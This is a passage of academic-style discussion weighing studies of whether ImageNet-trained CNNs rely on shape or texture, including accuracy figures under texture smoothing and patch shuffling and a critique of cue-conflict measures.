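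This difference is part of a debate about photographs. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the object that the texture came from. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy a ResNet50 network kept:

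| Change to the image | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Smoothing away texture | 80% |
| Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid of patches, which disrupts overall shape | 83% |
| Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid of patches, which disrupts local shape | 28% |
| Removing color | 92% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. They criticize the conflict images for giving texture an advantage, because texture covered the background as well as the object.

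Their own comparison has a similar problem. In their measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in an image, but shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. Accuracy might have fallen further if they had weakened texture as much as shape. They also acknowledge that shuffling adds artificial edges between patches, which could themselves cause errors.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that a ResNet-50's measured preference for texture was 0.77 on the conflict images but 0.49 on images they designed to show shape or texture more clearly. But each image they designed shows only one cue, so the 0.49 measures how well the network recognizes the cues separately, not which one it would follow if both were present.

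They also criticize reporting preference as a ratio. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same ratio as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%, although the second uses both cues far more. On the conflict images, the answers of the networks they tested matched the shape 4% and the texture 21% of the time on average, so about three quarters matched neither.

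Two-label Colored-MNIST doesn't have this last problem, because every answer on a conflict image matches either the color or the digit. But the results of turning its digits gray would still be hard to interpret. A gray digit has ink in both channels, which never happens in the red-and-green training data, so a wrong answer could be due to the unfamiliar input as much as the missing color.
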